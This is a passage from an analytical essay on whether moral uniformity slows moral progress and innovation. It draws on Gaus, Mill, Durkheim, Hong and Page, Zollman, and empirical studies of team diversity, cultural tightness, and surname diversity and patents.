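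For any set of guesses, the squared error of their average is never larger than the average of their squared errors. Each guess's error is the difference between the guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squared differences and a cross term. The cross terms cancel over the whole group because the differences above and below the average balance. The guesses' average squared error therefore equals the squared error of their average plus their average squared difference from it, which cannot be negative.

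Adding diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the group's error. The equation subtracts the variance, but a new guess usually changes the average squared error too.

| Guesses, if the true value is 10 | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 and 12 | 34 | 25 | 9 |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 and 14 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the guess of 6 with a guess of 2 makes the group more diverse but less accurate, and replacing it with 8 does the opposite. More diversity is certain to help only when the average squared error stays the same, as the first and last rows show. Guesses of 12 and 14 have the same average squared error as guesses of 6 and 12, but they are both too high, so their errors don't cancel. Romaniega also stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the theorem. If everyone guesses correctly, the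 group must be right, but no amount of diversity guarantees that it will be.

Gaus claims that a community will often predict less well if everybody adopts the same model, even the best one available. If the true value is 10 and two models predict 6 and 12, the average has a squared error of 1 and the better prediction has 4, which supports his claim. If they predict 6 and 11, the average has a squared error of 2.25 and the better prediction only 1. Gaus accepts that an excellent model can beat the average. But people often don't know in advance which model is excellent, and averaging is then a reasonable precaution.

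The town's residents could use this method to estimate how many explosions a new furnace would cause, since they would eventually learn the true number. The theorem can't help them decide how many explosions a warm house is worth, because they will never learn a true value for that, and without one there is no error to measure.

### Agreeing too soon

A community can also give up a good answer that somebody has already found. In a model the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2010, researchers choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. Each uses the one that currently seems better, then revises their opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A few unlucky results can persuade everyone to abandon the better treatment. Because nobody uses a treatment they think is worse, they then stop collecting the evidence that would correct them.

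Suppose the town's old furnace works on 50 per cent of days, as everybody knows, and a new one would work on 60 per cent. A builder tries the new one for five days. There is about a 32 per cent chance that it works on no more than two of them and looks worse than the old one. If all the other builders hear of this result and trust it, nobody tries the new furnace again. If some of them haven't heard, or think he built it badly, they keep testing and may discover that he was unlucky.

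Zollman found that communities were more likely to settle on the better treatment when their members heard from fewer colleagues, although they took longer to do so. Strong initial opinions had a similar effect, because stubborn researchers kept testing a treatment that others had dropped. But when researchers were both stubborn and poorly connected, the disagreement lasted too long and the community did worse. His model therefore supports disagreement that eventually ends, but does not support keeping a town permanently divided.

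In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that less communication helps only in a narrow range of hard problems, with few researchers, little data and only a slight difference between the options. In easier cases, well-connected communities are just as reliable and reach the answer sooner. For example, if the builder tests the furnace for 100 days instead of five, the chance that the furnace works on fewer than 50 of them is below 2 per cent, so one report is enough for everybody.

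Moral questions may well fall within that narrow range, because a town has only a few chances to see how a new way of raising children or treating debtors turns out, the results take years to appear, and the differences may be small. But Zollman's researchers all agree on what counts as a recovery, while residents who watch the same children grow up may disagree about whether they have turned out well.

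### When people want different things

The ring experiment has the same limitation. Hong and Page suggest that the solutions could be designs for petrol engines, valued by how efficient the engines are. Each solver who takes over from another then agrees that the design they receive is better than the one before. Gaus thinks this is too much to assume about most moral and political questions, because people who sort the world differently may also disagree about how good an option is.

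Without that agreement, a relay may never end. If Alf cares most about safety and Betty about warmth, he will propose banning the furnace and she will propose allowing it again, much like Thompson's solvers moving back and forth between two equal solutions. They could agree to make only changes that both consider improvements, but they might then get stuck sooner than either would alone. Romaniega uses this kind of deadlock to prove a rival theorem, in which one member's suggestion can cancel another's and a group chosen for ability beats a fully diverse one. He doesn't claim that the theorem has social relevance, but offers it as evidence that the choice of assumptions determines whether ability or diversity comes out ahead.

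The solvers on the ring are about as morally uniform as they could be. They share one standard of value and one picture of how the solutions are arranged, and differ only in the steps they take. A town whose residents all held the same values could contain all 1,320 rules. So the experiment gives the town no reason to want people with different values, but it does give a reason to worry about rules that restrict what everyone may try. If a shared rule forbids a certain step, all the residents will get stuck wherever only that step would help, however varied their methods are otherwise. The town's rule about risk could leave its inventors stuck in this way.

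How much Betty's discoveries help Alf depends on how far their values overlap. Suppose there are ten untried options, and Alf would prefer only one of them to what he has now. Betty examines all ten and recommends her favourite. If she shares his values, her favourite will be the one he wants. If her values are unrelated to his, there is only a one in ten chance that it will be. He would do better to ask her to describe everything she found and then judge for himself, provided he can understand her description.

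Gaus calls this difficulty the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. The people most likely to see what someone has missed are also the people whose ideas that person finds hardest to understand or take seriously. His solution is a chain of intermediaries. A radical atheist and an evangelical Christian may each dismiss the other as deluded or evil. But the evangelical might listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, who talks to the atheist. Ideas could then pass between the evangelical and the atheist even though the two never speak.

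It is uncertain how many useful ideas would pass along the chain. If each person passed on half of the useful ideas they heard, only an eighth would make it through the three conversations linking the evangelical to the atheist. Still, the chain only requires neighbours who share enough standards to recognise a good idea when they hear one, and most residents of a town probably have a few such neighbours.

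The argument from problem-solving is therefore strongest where people's values overlap but their categories or predictions differ. Gaus mentions someone who thinks of punishment simply as time in prison. A magistrate who thinks this way sees six months and seven months as similar punishments and keeps adjusting the length of sentences, perhaps until no change reduces theft further. A neighbour who sorts punishments by what they do for the victim might suggest making thieves repay what they took. If both want less theft and less suffering, the magistrate can see whether the neighbour's idea works better once the town has tried it. But if the magistrate believes that thieves deserve prison whatever the effects, he won't count repayment as an improvement.

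## Moral change and changing circumstances

Anyone who claims that uniformity slows moral progress first has to explain what would count as progress, because people can judge the same reform differently. If thieves had to repay what they took instead of going to prison, and theft halved, a magistrate who believes that thieves deserve prison could still call the reform a disgrace while his neighbours called it progress.

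### What moral progress could mean

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reject defining moral progress as following the correct moral rules more closely, partly because this leaves out other improvements, such as acting from better motives. The definition also tempts people to measure progress by whatever rules they currently believe are correct. People have often been wrong about morality, and Buchanan and Powell see no reason to think that the sources of those mistakes have disappeared.

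Their own account is pluralist, because it recognises several kinds of moral progress that do not reduce to one. It is also provisional, because they expect people to revise both their moral rules and their ideas about what progress is. There can still be a truth about progress under such an account, since a person can believe that moral truths are permanent and doubt that anyone knows them all.

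Buchanan and Powell don't count every welcome change as moral progress. If an epidemic made workers so scarce that masters had to stop beating their servants, the servants would be better off. But this would be moral progress in the strong sense only if the masters had become better at moral thinking or feeling, or had made better use of the moral abilities they already had.

A master who thinks that beatings keep order would deny that ending them improved anything. Anyone who calls the change progress is using a standard that the master rejects, and the pluralist account doesn't supply one that he has to accept. The account does help people decide how far to trust each judgment. Buchanan and Powell think that judgments about progress are more reliable when people know the relevant facts, have considered other rules, hear from those who disagree, and guard against predictable biases.

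Great inequality is one source of bias. Buchanan and Powell cite a letter that Alexis de Tocqueville quoted, written by an aristocratic woman in France before the revolution. She begins as a caring grandmother, then approves of the authorities breaking the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanging thirteen others. Inequality can also produce false evidence that seems to justify it. If the town keeps servants' children out of school, few of them will show what they could have learned, and their masters may conclude that teaching them is pointless. Lively moral disagreement among the masters might do little to correct this if the servants have no say.

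People might instead measure progress by how close a society is to an ideal one. Buchanan and Powell, following Gaus, see a dilemma in this. An ideal that resembles present society is easier to judge but probably reflects its prejudices, while nobody knows enough about a remote ideal to be sure it is ideal. They agree with Gaus that small improvements are usually the responsible aim. Such improvements can leave a society's worst injustices untouched, but Buchanan and Powell think this risk is generally worth taking, at least where disadvantaged people have a real voice and the society tolerates bold "experiments of living".

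### Mill's experiments of living

The phrase "experiments of living" comes from the third chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that people are fallible and that most of their truths are only half-truths, so they need to compare different ways of life as well as different opinions. He holds that a community learns what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it.

Mill accepts that customs are evidence of what other people have learned. But their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even a custom that suits most people may not suit someone with an unusual character or in unusual circumstances. A person who follows a custom only because it is the custom also gets no practice in judging, and Mill thought moral powers, like muscles, weaken without use. If he was right, people who have always obeyed the town's rules may be slow to notice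 when a rule stops working.

Mill expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice, but a community that suppresses all experiments will suppress those few as well.

He allows experiments only where they don't injure others, and even says that rigid rules of justice develop people's concern for one another. So he offers little help to the builder, whose furnace endangers his neighbours. This seems to limit the argument severely, since many of the greatest moral changes have been about how people treat others. But people can often experiment by being stricter than the rules require. A master who suspects that beating servants is wrong can stop without harming anyone. The town's five prohibitions leave him free to do this, but they don't let the clerk find out whether revealing a fraud would do good. So they hinder people from discovering that a rule is too strict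 much more than from discovering that it is too lax.

Mill's historical evidence is weak. He credits Europe's progress wholly to its variety of characters and cultures, and claims that China had stood still for thousands of years because its people all followed the same maxims. But the Chinese were using paper money and movable type in the eleventh century. Europe and China also differed in geography, government and trade, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of moral uniformity even if Mill had his history right.

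Deliberate experiments can be hard to interpret too. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses New Lanark, the Scottish mill village that Owen ran in the early nineteenth century. Owen housed his workers better and educated their children before putting them to work, and the village made him a great deal of money. He concluded that his principles applied to "all times, persons, and circumstances". But he didn't share his methods or data, and because he changed housing, schooling and discipline together, nobody can tell which change produced the results.

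People would also disagree about whether the village was a success. Owen wanted an orderly and disciplined population, but Mill wanted people to choose their own plans of life and would have counted the village's discipline against it. A reader of Schliesser's essay argued from such cases that trial and error can show people how to reach a goal, but that they have to agree on the goal first.

Many moral practices depend on factual claims, which an experiment can refute even when people disagree about what is good. Suppose the masters say that servants' children can't learn to read. If one household teaches a servant's child to read, everyone can see that the claim is false, even without a control group. The masters can no longer use that excuse, though they may find another.

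A way of life can also fail by its own standards. Schliesser describes a 1991 article by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats Mill's upbringing as an experiment by his father, who raised him on the principles of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. When Mill had a mental crisis, he found no remedy in Bentham's theories and reasonably took this as evidence against them, though one unhappy life cannot show that a theory is wrong for everybody.

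An experiment's results are easier to trust when the people who live with them help to interpret them. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson treats the systems of free labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments, and stresses that freed people contested the terms of their work. She argues that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret an experiment. Owen designed New Lanark for his workers without involving them in the design.

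So experiments in living can provide evidence, although it is much less clear-cut than Mill implies. They are most useful for challenging a practice that people defend by its effects. They would not change the magistrate's mind, because his belief that thieves deserve prison implies no prediction that could turn out to be false.

### Durkheim on saints and criminals

Durkheim thought a society could learn even from crime. In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), he describes a crime as an act that offends strong collective feelings. A kind of crime would disappear only if everybody shared the feelings against it at full strength, but people with such strong feelings would also react to lesser offences. A society of saints would be free of ordinary crimes, but small faults would cause as much scandal there as ordinary offences do elsewhere, and the saints would punish them as crimes.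 Durkheim supports this by claiming that, as respect for the individual grew, violence became rarer and the law began to punish insults, slander and fraud that it had once ignored.

Durkheim argues that moral feelings strong enough to end all crime would be too rigid to change. Where crime exists, these feelings are still flexible, and the criminal sometimes anticipates the morality of the future. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, and Durkheim even thinks his condemnation was just. Yet his independence of thought helped prepare a new morality, which Athens needed because its traditions no longer fitted its circumstances. Durkheim says the same of the medieval heretics who came before modern freedom of thought.

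In the preface, Durkheim calls it childish to accuse him of excusing crime, because it is as normal for societies to punish crimes as to have them.

His argument assumes that a society's moral feelings grow stronger or weaker together, but they often don't. English judges ruled in 1991 that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, a generation after Parliament had legalised private homosexual acts. People had become stricter about one kind of conduct and more lenient about another. Similarly, a town might end murder and still tolerate someone like Socrates.

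Durkheim also chose lawbreakers whom later generations admired, but most burglars don't anticipate later moral views. Socrates questioned and taught people, so a town that permits free discussion could have reformers like him without any crime. The town's five rules allow people to say that the rules are wrong. Durkheim's argument is more convincing for communities that punish dissent itself, and for rules that people can test only by breaking them, such as the clerk's duty of secrecy.

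### Moral monoculture

Uniformity could be a problem even for a town whose rules are right, because circumstances change. Gaus assumes that the best rule for a society depends partly on its population density, technology, economy and forms of family life. If so, a society that has found the best rule for now still has a reason to hope that some people will keep supporting rival rules. When nobody does, Gaus calls the society a moral monoculture with respect to that rule. He compares moral diversity to biodiversity. A monoculture may thrive in one environment and collapse in another, while a diverse system performs more steadily because, when conditions change, some of its members are already suited to the new ones.

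A society whose members all act alike may still not be a monoculture in this sense, because they may support different rules. In the Reconciliation Game, Alf and Betty can both follow Alf's rule while Betty still thinks hers is better. If conditions later favour her rule, she can explain and defend it straight away. Gaus adds that the rival views have to be far apart, and that many small differences don't amount to diversity. This makes sense, because a slight variation on an obsolete rule will probably be obsolete too.

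Gaus's example is sexual ethics. Before effective contraception and antibiotics, rules against sex outside marriage may have served important moral goals, though they limited freedom. Dissidents in the nineteenth century argued for greater sexual freedom. Gaus says that when medicine advanced and women gained economic opportunities, the dissidents' views were available, so morality could adjust quickly. Societies with less dissent, "perhaps some Catholic societies", found it harder to adjust, he says, and had more untreated sexually transmitted disease and more unnecessary deaths.

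Gaus cites no evidence for this history. The new medicine plausibly made sex outside marriage less dangerous, and sexual freedom did have advocates in the nineteenth century. But he doesn't show that their arguments sped up the later change. He also doesn't show that Catholic societies had less dissent, that they adjusted more slowly, or that more of their people died as a result. If there was such a pattern, differences in wealth, law or access to doctors might explain it. A fair test would compare places that got the new medicine at about the same time but had different amounts of open dissent beforehand.

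Some people would also reject his assumption that circumstances matter. If sex outside marriage is wrong whatever its consequences, contraception doesn't make it right. But most people let circumstances affect at least some of their moral rules. Buchanan and Powell, for example, think an unjust society where poor unmarried mothers get little support might do better to keep the norm against unmarried women having children, even though abandoning it looks like progress elsewhere.

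### Two rules and changing weather

A community can benefit from keeping two rival rules in use when each suits different conditions. Suppose that rule A, about sharing land and water, doubles a farming town's resources in a wet year and multiplies them by 0.4 in a dry year. Rule B has the reverse effects, and wet and dry years alternate.

If everyone follows rule A, 100 units of resources become 200 after a wet year and 80 after the following dry year. That is an average multiplier of about 0.89 a year (the square root of 0.8), so the town becomes poorer. Everyone following rule B would do equally badly. Now suppose half the town follows each rule, and the residents pool their resources at the end of every year and divide them equally. In a wet year, the half following rule A turns 50 units into 100, and the half following rule B turns 50 into 20. The town then has 120 units, so it has grown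 by a factor of 1.2, and it grows by the same factor in a dry year.

| Resources after ten years, starting from 100 | Wet and dry years alternate | Every year is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows rule A | 33 | 102,400 |
| Everyone follows rule B | 33 | 0.01 |
| Half follow each rule and pool resources | 619 | 619 |

Uniformity works much better than diversity if conditions stay fixed and the town has the right rule. Even if the weather varies, a town that always follows rule A does better in the long run than an evenly split one, provided more than about 68 per cent of years are wet.

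The split also helps only if the two halves pool their resources. If each half kept its own, each would lose a fifth of them every two years, just as a uniform town does. With pooling, the followers of rule A have to give 40 of their 100 units after the first wet year to people whose rule they think is wrong. They are unlikely to keep doing this unless the whole town accepts a rule about sharing, so this kind of diversity depends on some uniformity.

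A town might do better by changing its rule when the weather changes. If wet and dry spells each last ten years, the evenly split town multiplies its resources by about 6.2 in each spell. A uniform town multiplies them by about 205 if it takes one year to switch to the right rule, by about 8.2 if it takes three, and by only 1.6 if it takes four. So uniform conduct is better than an even split if the town can switch within three years.

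This fits Gaus's argument well, because a few dissidents who keep defending the unused rule might shorten the delay. But a very uniform town could switch fast if everybody follows the same authority and that authority notices that circumstances have changed. Mill remarked that his contemporaries all had to dress alike, although the fashion changed once or twice a year. Conformity may delay people in discovering that a rule needs changing, but help them change it faster once they do.

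Switching rules quickly doesn't help if conditions change just as quickly. If wet and dry years alternate and the town always adopts the rule that worked last year, it will have the wrong rule every year and lose 60 per cent of its resources each time.

### Fewer cultures

The economist Robin Hanson fears that uniformity has become a problem for the whole world. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, starts from the claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. Hanson believes that the same is true of cultures, and that competition between them has almost stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he writes that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national cultures, and then to a single dominant elite culture. Health, wealth and peace have meanwhile made it rare for a culture to die out.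 Activists still push for large changes, but mostly ones that do little to help a culture survive. Hanson calls this cultural drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that the main remaining selection pressure is that some cultures have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect.

The number of cultures could matter a great deal. Suppose each culture has an independent 1 per cent chance of already having the norms that some new situation requires. With 300 cultures, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one has them, compared with 1 per cent with only one culture.

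Cultures are hard to count, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of consensus about what a culture is. Gaus also describes the modern world very differently from Hanson. He thinks the old Judeo-Christian West has broken up into a complex mix of religious, spiritual and secular outlooks, and he cites surveys that found clear moral differences between countries. If he is right, much of the variety has moved inside nations. Hanson could reply that variety within a culture is a poor substitute for variety between cultures, but this depends on whether his comparison with species holds. Unlike a species, which can't choose to copy another's genes, people can adopt another group's norms within their lifetimes.

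One reader of Hanson's blog asked why anyone should oppose cultural drift, since it also produced the values by which people now judge it. Hanson can answer that a culture has to survive whatever its values are. That is a good answer about survival, but survival isn't moral progress, since a culture might spread by conquering and enslaving its neighbours. Hanson also counts famine and war among the things that used to eliminate failing cultures, while most people would consider less of either an improvement. He gives a reason to worry about how a uniform world would cope with a crisis, but little reason to think that past competition between cultures improved anyone's morality.

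### Progress that ends a diversity of practice

Some moral progress makes people more alike. Where some people own slaves and others refuse to, abolition removes a difference in moral practice, and hardly anyone would bring slavery back for the sake of variety. It also wouldn't make sense to keep a few slaveholders in case conditions changed. Everybody shared the gains and losses in the example of the two rules, whereas slaveholders keep the gains of slavery and make the people they enslave bear the losses.

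This refutes the view that moral diversity in conduct is always worth keeping. Defenders of diversity can still reply that people had to disagree about slavery before they could end it. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) recounts in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all took it for an unalterable fact. This began to change in the late 1780s, when a small group of London activists started campaigning against the trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a deeply religious man who had taken part in the trade without moral scruples. He came to look back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Although he was conscientious, he had apparently failed to see what was wrong with the trade because nearly everyone accepted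 it.

But disagreement wasn't enough by itself. Some people had condemned slavery long before the 1780s without starting a national movement. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the movement's timing mainly to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath.

The early campaigners were not very diverse either. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers, and Quakers in Philadelphia had forbidden their members to own slaves in 1776. Much of the dissent that changed the wider society therefore came from a religious community with strict shared rules. The Quakers' uniformity may have helped, because a member who gave up slaveholding did not have to do so alone.

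Moral disagreement can also end in war. Buchanan and Powell value progress more when people achieve it by moral means. They contrast the United States, where about 700,000 combatants died in the Civil War, with the British Empire, which they say abolished slavery without bloodshed. This overstates the contrast, since hundreds of enslaved people died in the Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32 and the reprisals that followed. Mill hoped that people would learn from their differences, but in the United States one side finally imposed its rule on the other by force.

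Abolition reduced one kind of diversity but made others possible. Formerly enslaved people could begin to choose where they lived and what work they did, at least where they won terms that allowed it. A town can forbid slavery without exception and still let a resident argue that the ban is a mistake. Mill would want the town to allow this, because he thought that people hold even the best beliefs mechanically when nobody has to defend the reasons for them. But residents whose grandparents were slaves would find that argument much harder to listen to than their neighbours would.

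## Evidence on uniformity, innovation and output

Researchers can test whether uniformity makes a community less productive without agreeing on what counts as moral progress, because they can count patents or late deliveries. Moral diversity is harder to measure, and very few have tried. Most have recorded how much people differ in skills, ethnicity or surnames, or how strictly a society enforces its norms, and all of these can vary while moral views stay the same. For example, bakers, masons and nurses from ten countries could all follow the same five moral rules.

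### Teams that disagree about the job

A 1999 study of 92 work groups at one relocation company, by Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, seems to show that differences in values harm a team. The researchers surveyed employees, then obtained performance data and supervisors' assessments of matters such as on-time delivery. According to Haidt and colleagues' summary, teams with more varied values were less effective and efficient and had lower morale, while teams with more varied knowledge and perspectives were more effective. Neale adds that teams more varied in age and sex had higher morale.

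However, the researchers used "values" to mean views about the team's real task, goal or mission. Stanford GSB (1999), the business school where Neale taught, used the more accurate name "value-goal diversity". Two removal men can disagree about whether speed matters more than careful packing while both think it wrong to steal from a customer, and a Catholic and an atheist can agree completely about the schedule. So the study suggests that teams do better when their members share a goal, as Hong and Page's simulated problem solvers all did, but it provides very little evidence about morals. Poor performance could also cause the disagreement, since a team that keeps arriving late has more reason to argue about its priorities than one with satisfied customers.

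Haidt and colleagues mention reviews that had found almost no research on value diversity and group performance. The one direct study they cite, from 1989, found that workers whose values matched their supervisor's were more satisfied and committed, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were more productive.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, cover far more teams. Günter Stahl and colleagues (2010) combined 108 studies of cultural diversity, with more than 10,000 teams, and found that diverse teams had more creativity but also more conflict. Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024) combined 615 reports and found that demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all associated with slightly better performance. The average correlations were below 0.1, which means that differences in diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance.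 The link was stronger for complex or creative work, but Wallrich and colleagues found few conditions in which it was large. Neither meta-analysis isolated moral disagreement, so they don't show how it affects teams.

In a 2019 study of Wikipedia, Feng Shi and colleagues analysed millions of edits and inferred each editor's politics from how much the editor contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Articles by balanced groups of editors with opposing politics were better than articles by like-minded groups, most clearly on political subjects but also on social issues and science. Politics overlaps with morality on questions such as abortion and punishment, so this is some evidence that moral disagreement can improve a team's work.

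But editors choose what to work on, so the articles that kept editors from both sides may have been those with unusually patient editors, whose patience could have improved the articles by itself. An encyclopedia is also a favourable case because readers expect it to cover both sides, whereas a product such as a furnace doesn't need to represent different opinions. The politically mixed groups also made more use of Wikipedia's policies, which bind all editors, so the study supports having varied opinions under shared rules but not removing the rules.

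### Strong norms and new ideas

A community may contain many moral opinions and still punish anyone who acts on an unusual one. Psychologists call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviation from them, and loose if its norms are weak and it tolerates more. Gelfand and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003, asking them to rate six statements such as "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". Ukraine was the loosest, with a score of 1.6, and Pakistan the tightest, with 12.3. The United States scored 5.1 and the United Kingdom 6.9.

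The respondents also judged how appropriate 12 kinds of behaviour, including arguing, singing and flirting, would be in 15 settings, such as a library, a funeral and a party. People in tighter nations thought fewer of these behaviours were appropriate (a correlation of 0.55). After allowing for national wealth, Gelfand and colleagues found that tight nations tended to have had denser populations in 1500 (0.77) and more territorial threats between 1918 and 2001 (0.41). They also tended to have fewer murders (−0.45) and more autocratic governments (0.47), and their people were less likely to sign petitions or join demonstrations (−0.40). If reformers need to protest, this lower participation is a reason to worry about moral progress in tight nations. The murder figures support Devlin and Hart's shared belief that people need some common restraints, although rulers of tight nations may just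 find it easier to suppress both crime and protest.

The study did not measure innovation or output, and its tightness scores don't suggest a simple connection with either. Singapore (10.4), South Korea (10.0), Norway (9.5) and Japan (8.6) are tight and rich, while Venezuela (3.7) and Ukraine are loose and much poorer. Tightness is also not the same as moral uniformity. Many of the norms concern manners, and someone who detests a norm can truthfully report that everyone follows it. Answers also varied widely within countries, and differences between nations accounted for only about 13 per cent of the variation in individual tightness ratings, although some of the rest will be measurement error. About half the respondents were students, and most national samples came from one or two cities. Gelfand and colleagues say that the causes they propose need further testing and probably run in both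 directions.

Tightness might still affect what people invent. Chua, Roth and Lemoine (2015), in *The Impact of Culture on Creativity*, studied an online platform where consumer brands hold contests for creative ideas, and interviewed marketing experts. People from tight countries were less likely than people from loose ones to enter contests aimed at foreign countries, and less likely to succeed in them. The disadvantage was larger when the two countries' cultures differed more. Audiences in tight countries were also less receptive to foreign ideas. But tightness could increase people's chances of success in contests aimed at their own country or a culturally similar one.

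Roth (2014), in *How Do Countries' Cultural Norms Impact Global Creativity?*, describes a contest for the Turkish branch of the retailer Carrefour. It drew 77 entrants from 27 countries, and the company chose an animation by a designer from Istanbul. Chua and Roth suggest in LSE Business Review that a Turkish designer probably understands the norms of a Turkish audience better than a foreigner does. This explanation makes the results less informative about creativity, because the client may have cared more about how well an idea suited local customers than about how original it was. Roth also reports that people from richer countries were less likely to enter but more likely to win if they did.

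Strict norms might likewise make the town's residents worse at designing things for strangers and better at designing things for one another, because they know what their neighbours expect. Whether the norms reduced the town's output would then depend on where it sold its goods. But Chua and colleagues treat tightness as a feature of whole countries, so their results can't show how unconventional people in a tight country fare compared with conventional ones.

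Studies inside organisations have found that strict norms, or "tightness", have mixed effects on creativity. *How cultural tightness relates to creativity in work teams* covers 532 employees in 147 teams at 13 organisations. Tighter teams were less creative when their members were less collectivist (less inclined to put the group first), but tightness had no clear effect in more collectivist teams. How fairly members felt the organisation treated them helped to explain the difference. According to *Through the Lens of Clarity*, seeing an organisation as tight boosted men's creativity but not women's. So the effect of strict norms may depend less on how strict they are than on who has to follow them and whether those people feel fairly treated.

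In a 2019 study, Joshua Jackson, Gelfand and two colleagues tracked American culture from 1800 to 2000 by comparing how often books used words associated with tightness and with looseness. As the culture loosened, measures of creativity such as patents rose, while measures of order worsened, with more debt and more teenage pregnancies. This looks like the trade of discipline for invention that the complaint about the town predicts.

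However, two things that both increase for 200 years will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Americans also built cities, railways and universities over that period, all of which could have increased patenting. Researchers can allow for shared trends statistically, but they still have only one country's history. In addition, books show how authors wrote, and the kinds of people who wrote and bought them changed a great deal. Loosening also does not necessarily mean that people disagree more about morality. Americans disagreed violently about slavery in 1860 and hardly at all in 2000, so their culture became both looser and, on that question, more uniform.

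### Surnames and patents

Surnames provide some of the best evidence that a kind of diversity increases output. *How Social Structure Drives Innovation* (Posch, Schulz and Henrich, 2024) uses census records to compare the variety of surnames in American counties between 1850 and 1940 with the number of patents. It measures variety by entropy, which is higher when a county has more surnames and when its people are spread more evenly among them.

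The main difficulty is that inventive places may attract immigrants, which would increase surname diversity even if diversity caused no inventions. Posch and colleagues address this using the fact that the same immigrants affect diversity differently in different counties. Suppose one county has 90 people called Green and 10 called Corleone, and another has the reverse. Both have a surname entropy of 0.47 bits. If 80 more Corleones move to each county, the first has 90 people with each name and its entropy rises to 1 bit, while the second's falls to 0.31. The researchers combined data on when people with different surnames reached America with data on which counties were attracting immigrants in general at those times. This let them estimate changes in surname diversity that local inventors were unlikely to have caused.

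For 1900 to 1940, they estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in surname entropy increased patents per 1,000 residents by 139 per cent of the average. A standard deviation measures how widely counties typically varied. In 1940 it was about the difference in surname entropy between Manhattan and Northampton County, Pennsylvania, 100 miles away. The same rise increased breakthrough patents, whose wording differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones, by an estimated 121 per cent of their average.

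Posch and colleagues tested several other explanations. If inventive counties had attracted more varied people, future surname diversity would have predicted past patents, but it did not. The effect changed little after controlling for population or the number of recent immigrants, and it was positive in all four major regions. People with the same surname were also more inventive in more diverse counties, so the results do not seem to come from a few talented families. These checks make it plausible that something about a mixed population increased invention, though something else about a county could still have both attracted varied newcomers and helped inventors.

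It is less clear whether surname diversity measures moral diversity. The researchers found that surnames cluster with occupations, and that greater surname diversity led to more varied occupations, weaker family ties and less segregation by surname on the same street. A baker who moves in next to a machinist can learn about machines even if they agree on every moral question. The researchers described surname diversity as a measure of social interaction in *Surname Diversity, Social Ties and Innovation* (2023), of social structure in the 2024 draft, and of cultural diversity in the published version, *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation* (2026). All three descriptions are reasonable, but none of them means moral diversity, because people who share a moral code, such as Quakers, can have many different surnames.

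The inventive counties may even have been more uniform in one moral respect. Posch and colleagues cite research linking close-knit kin networks with distrust of strangers and with moral parochialism, the tendency to give one's own group special moral treatment. If weaker family ties led people to treat strangers and relatives by the same rules, a baker could tell the machinist about an idea without expecting him to steal it. Inventors would then have benefited from both different knowledge and shared honesty. The town's bans on lying, theft and promise-breaking would support this kind of trust, but its rule about risk might stop anyone from building the invention.

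### Ethnic groups, religion and a ban on drink

Economists have studied ethnic diversity much more than moral diversity. They often measure diversity with an index of fractionalisation, the chance that two people picked at random from a population belong to different groups. If three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a town, the index is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.62. If everyone in the town shares one moral code, an index based on moral codes is zero.

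Alberto Alesina and Eliana La Ferrara reviewed this research in 2005, covering countries, cities and villages. They reasoned that people from different groups bring different skills, which can raise productivity, but may also find it harder to communicate or to agree on what their taxes should pay for. Countries with greater ethnic fractionalisation tended to grow more slowly, though the difference was smaller among richer countries. The effect may therefore depend on whether a country has institutions that let its groups cooperate. Poor institutions may also explain part of the result, because many of the most ethnically mixed countries are former colonies where outsiders drew the borders and set up the governments.

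An ethnic index seems to be a poor guide to people's values. In 2017, Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg compared ethnicity with survey answers about norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. Answers differed much more within ethnic groups than between them, and countries with more ethnic diversity did not have more diverse values. Civil conflict was more likely where values and ethnicity overlapped more. This fits Gaus's idea of a chain of intermediaries, since people who disagree with some members of their own group can more easily find allies in another. The weak link between ethnicity and values means that Alesina and La Ferrara's results can't serve as evidence about moral diversity.

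Religion is more closely connected with morality. Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni found that more religious countries and American states had fewer patents per person, with or without statistical controls. In a 2015 study of World Values Survey answers from 1980 to 2005, they found that more religious people tended to have less favourable attitudes to innovation, including to new ideas and taking risks. Religious communities may discourage inventions that challenge their beliefs. But scientific discoveries may also weaken religious belief, as the researchers assume in their theoretical model, so part of the correlation could come from innovation making people less religious.

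These studies also measure how religious people are, which is different from how much they agree. A country split equally between two devout and hostile faiths would count as very religious even though its people disagreed about a great deal, while a country of atheists who all accepted the same moral code would count as not religious.

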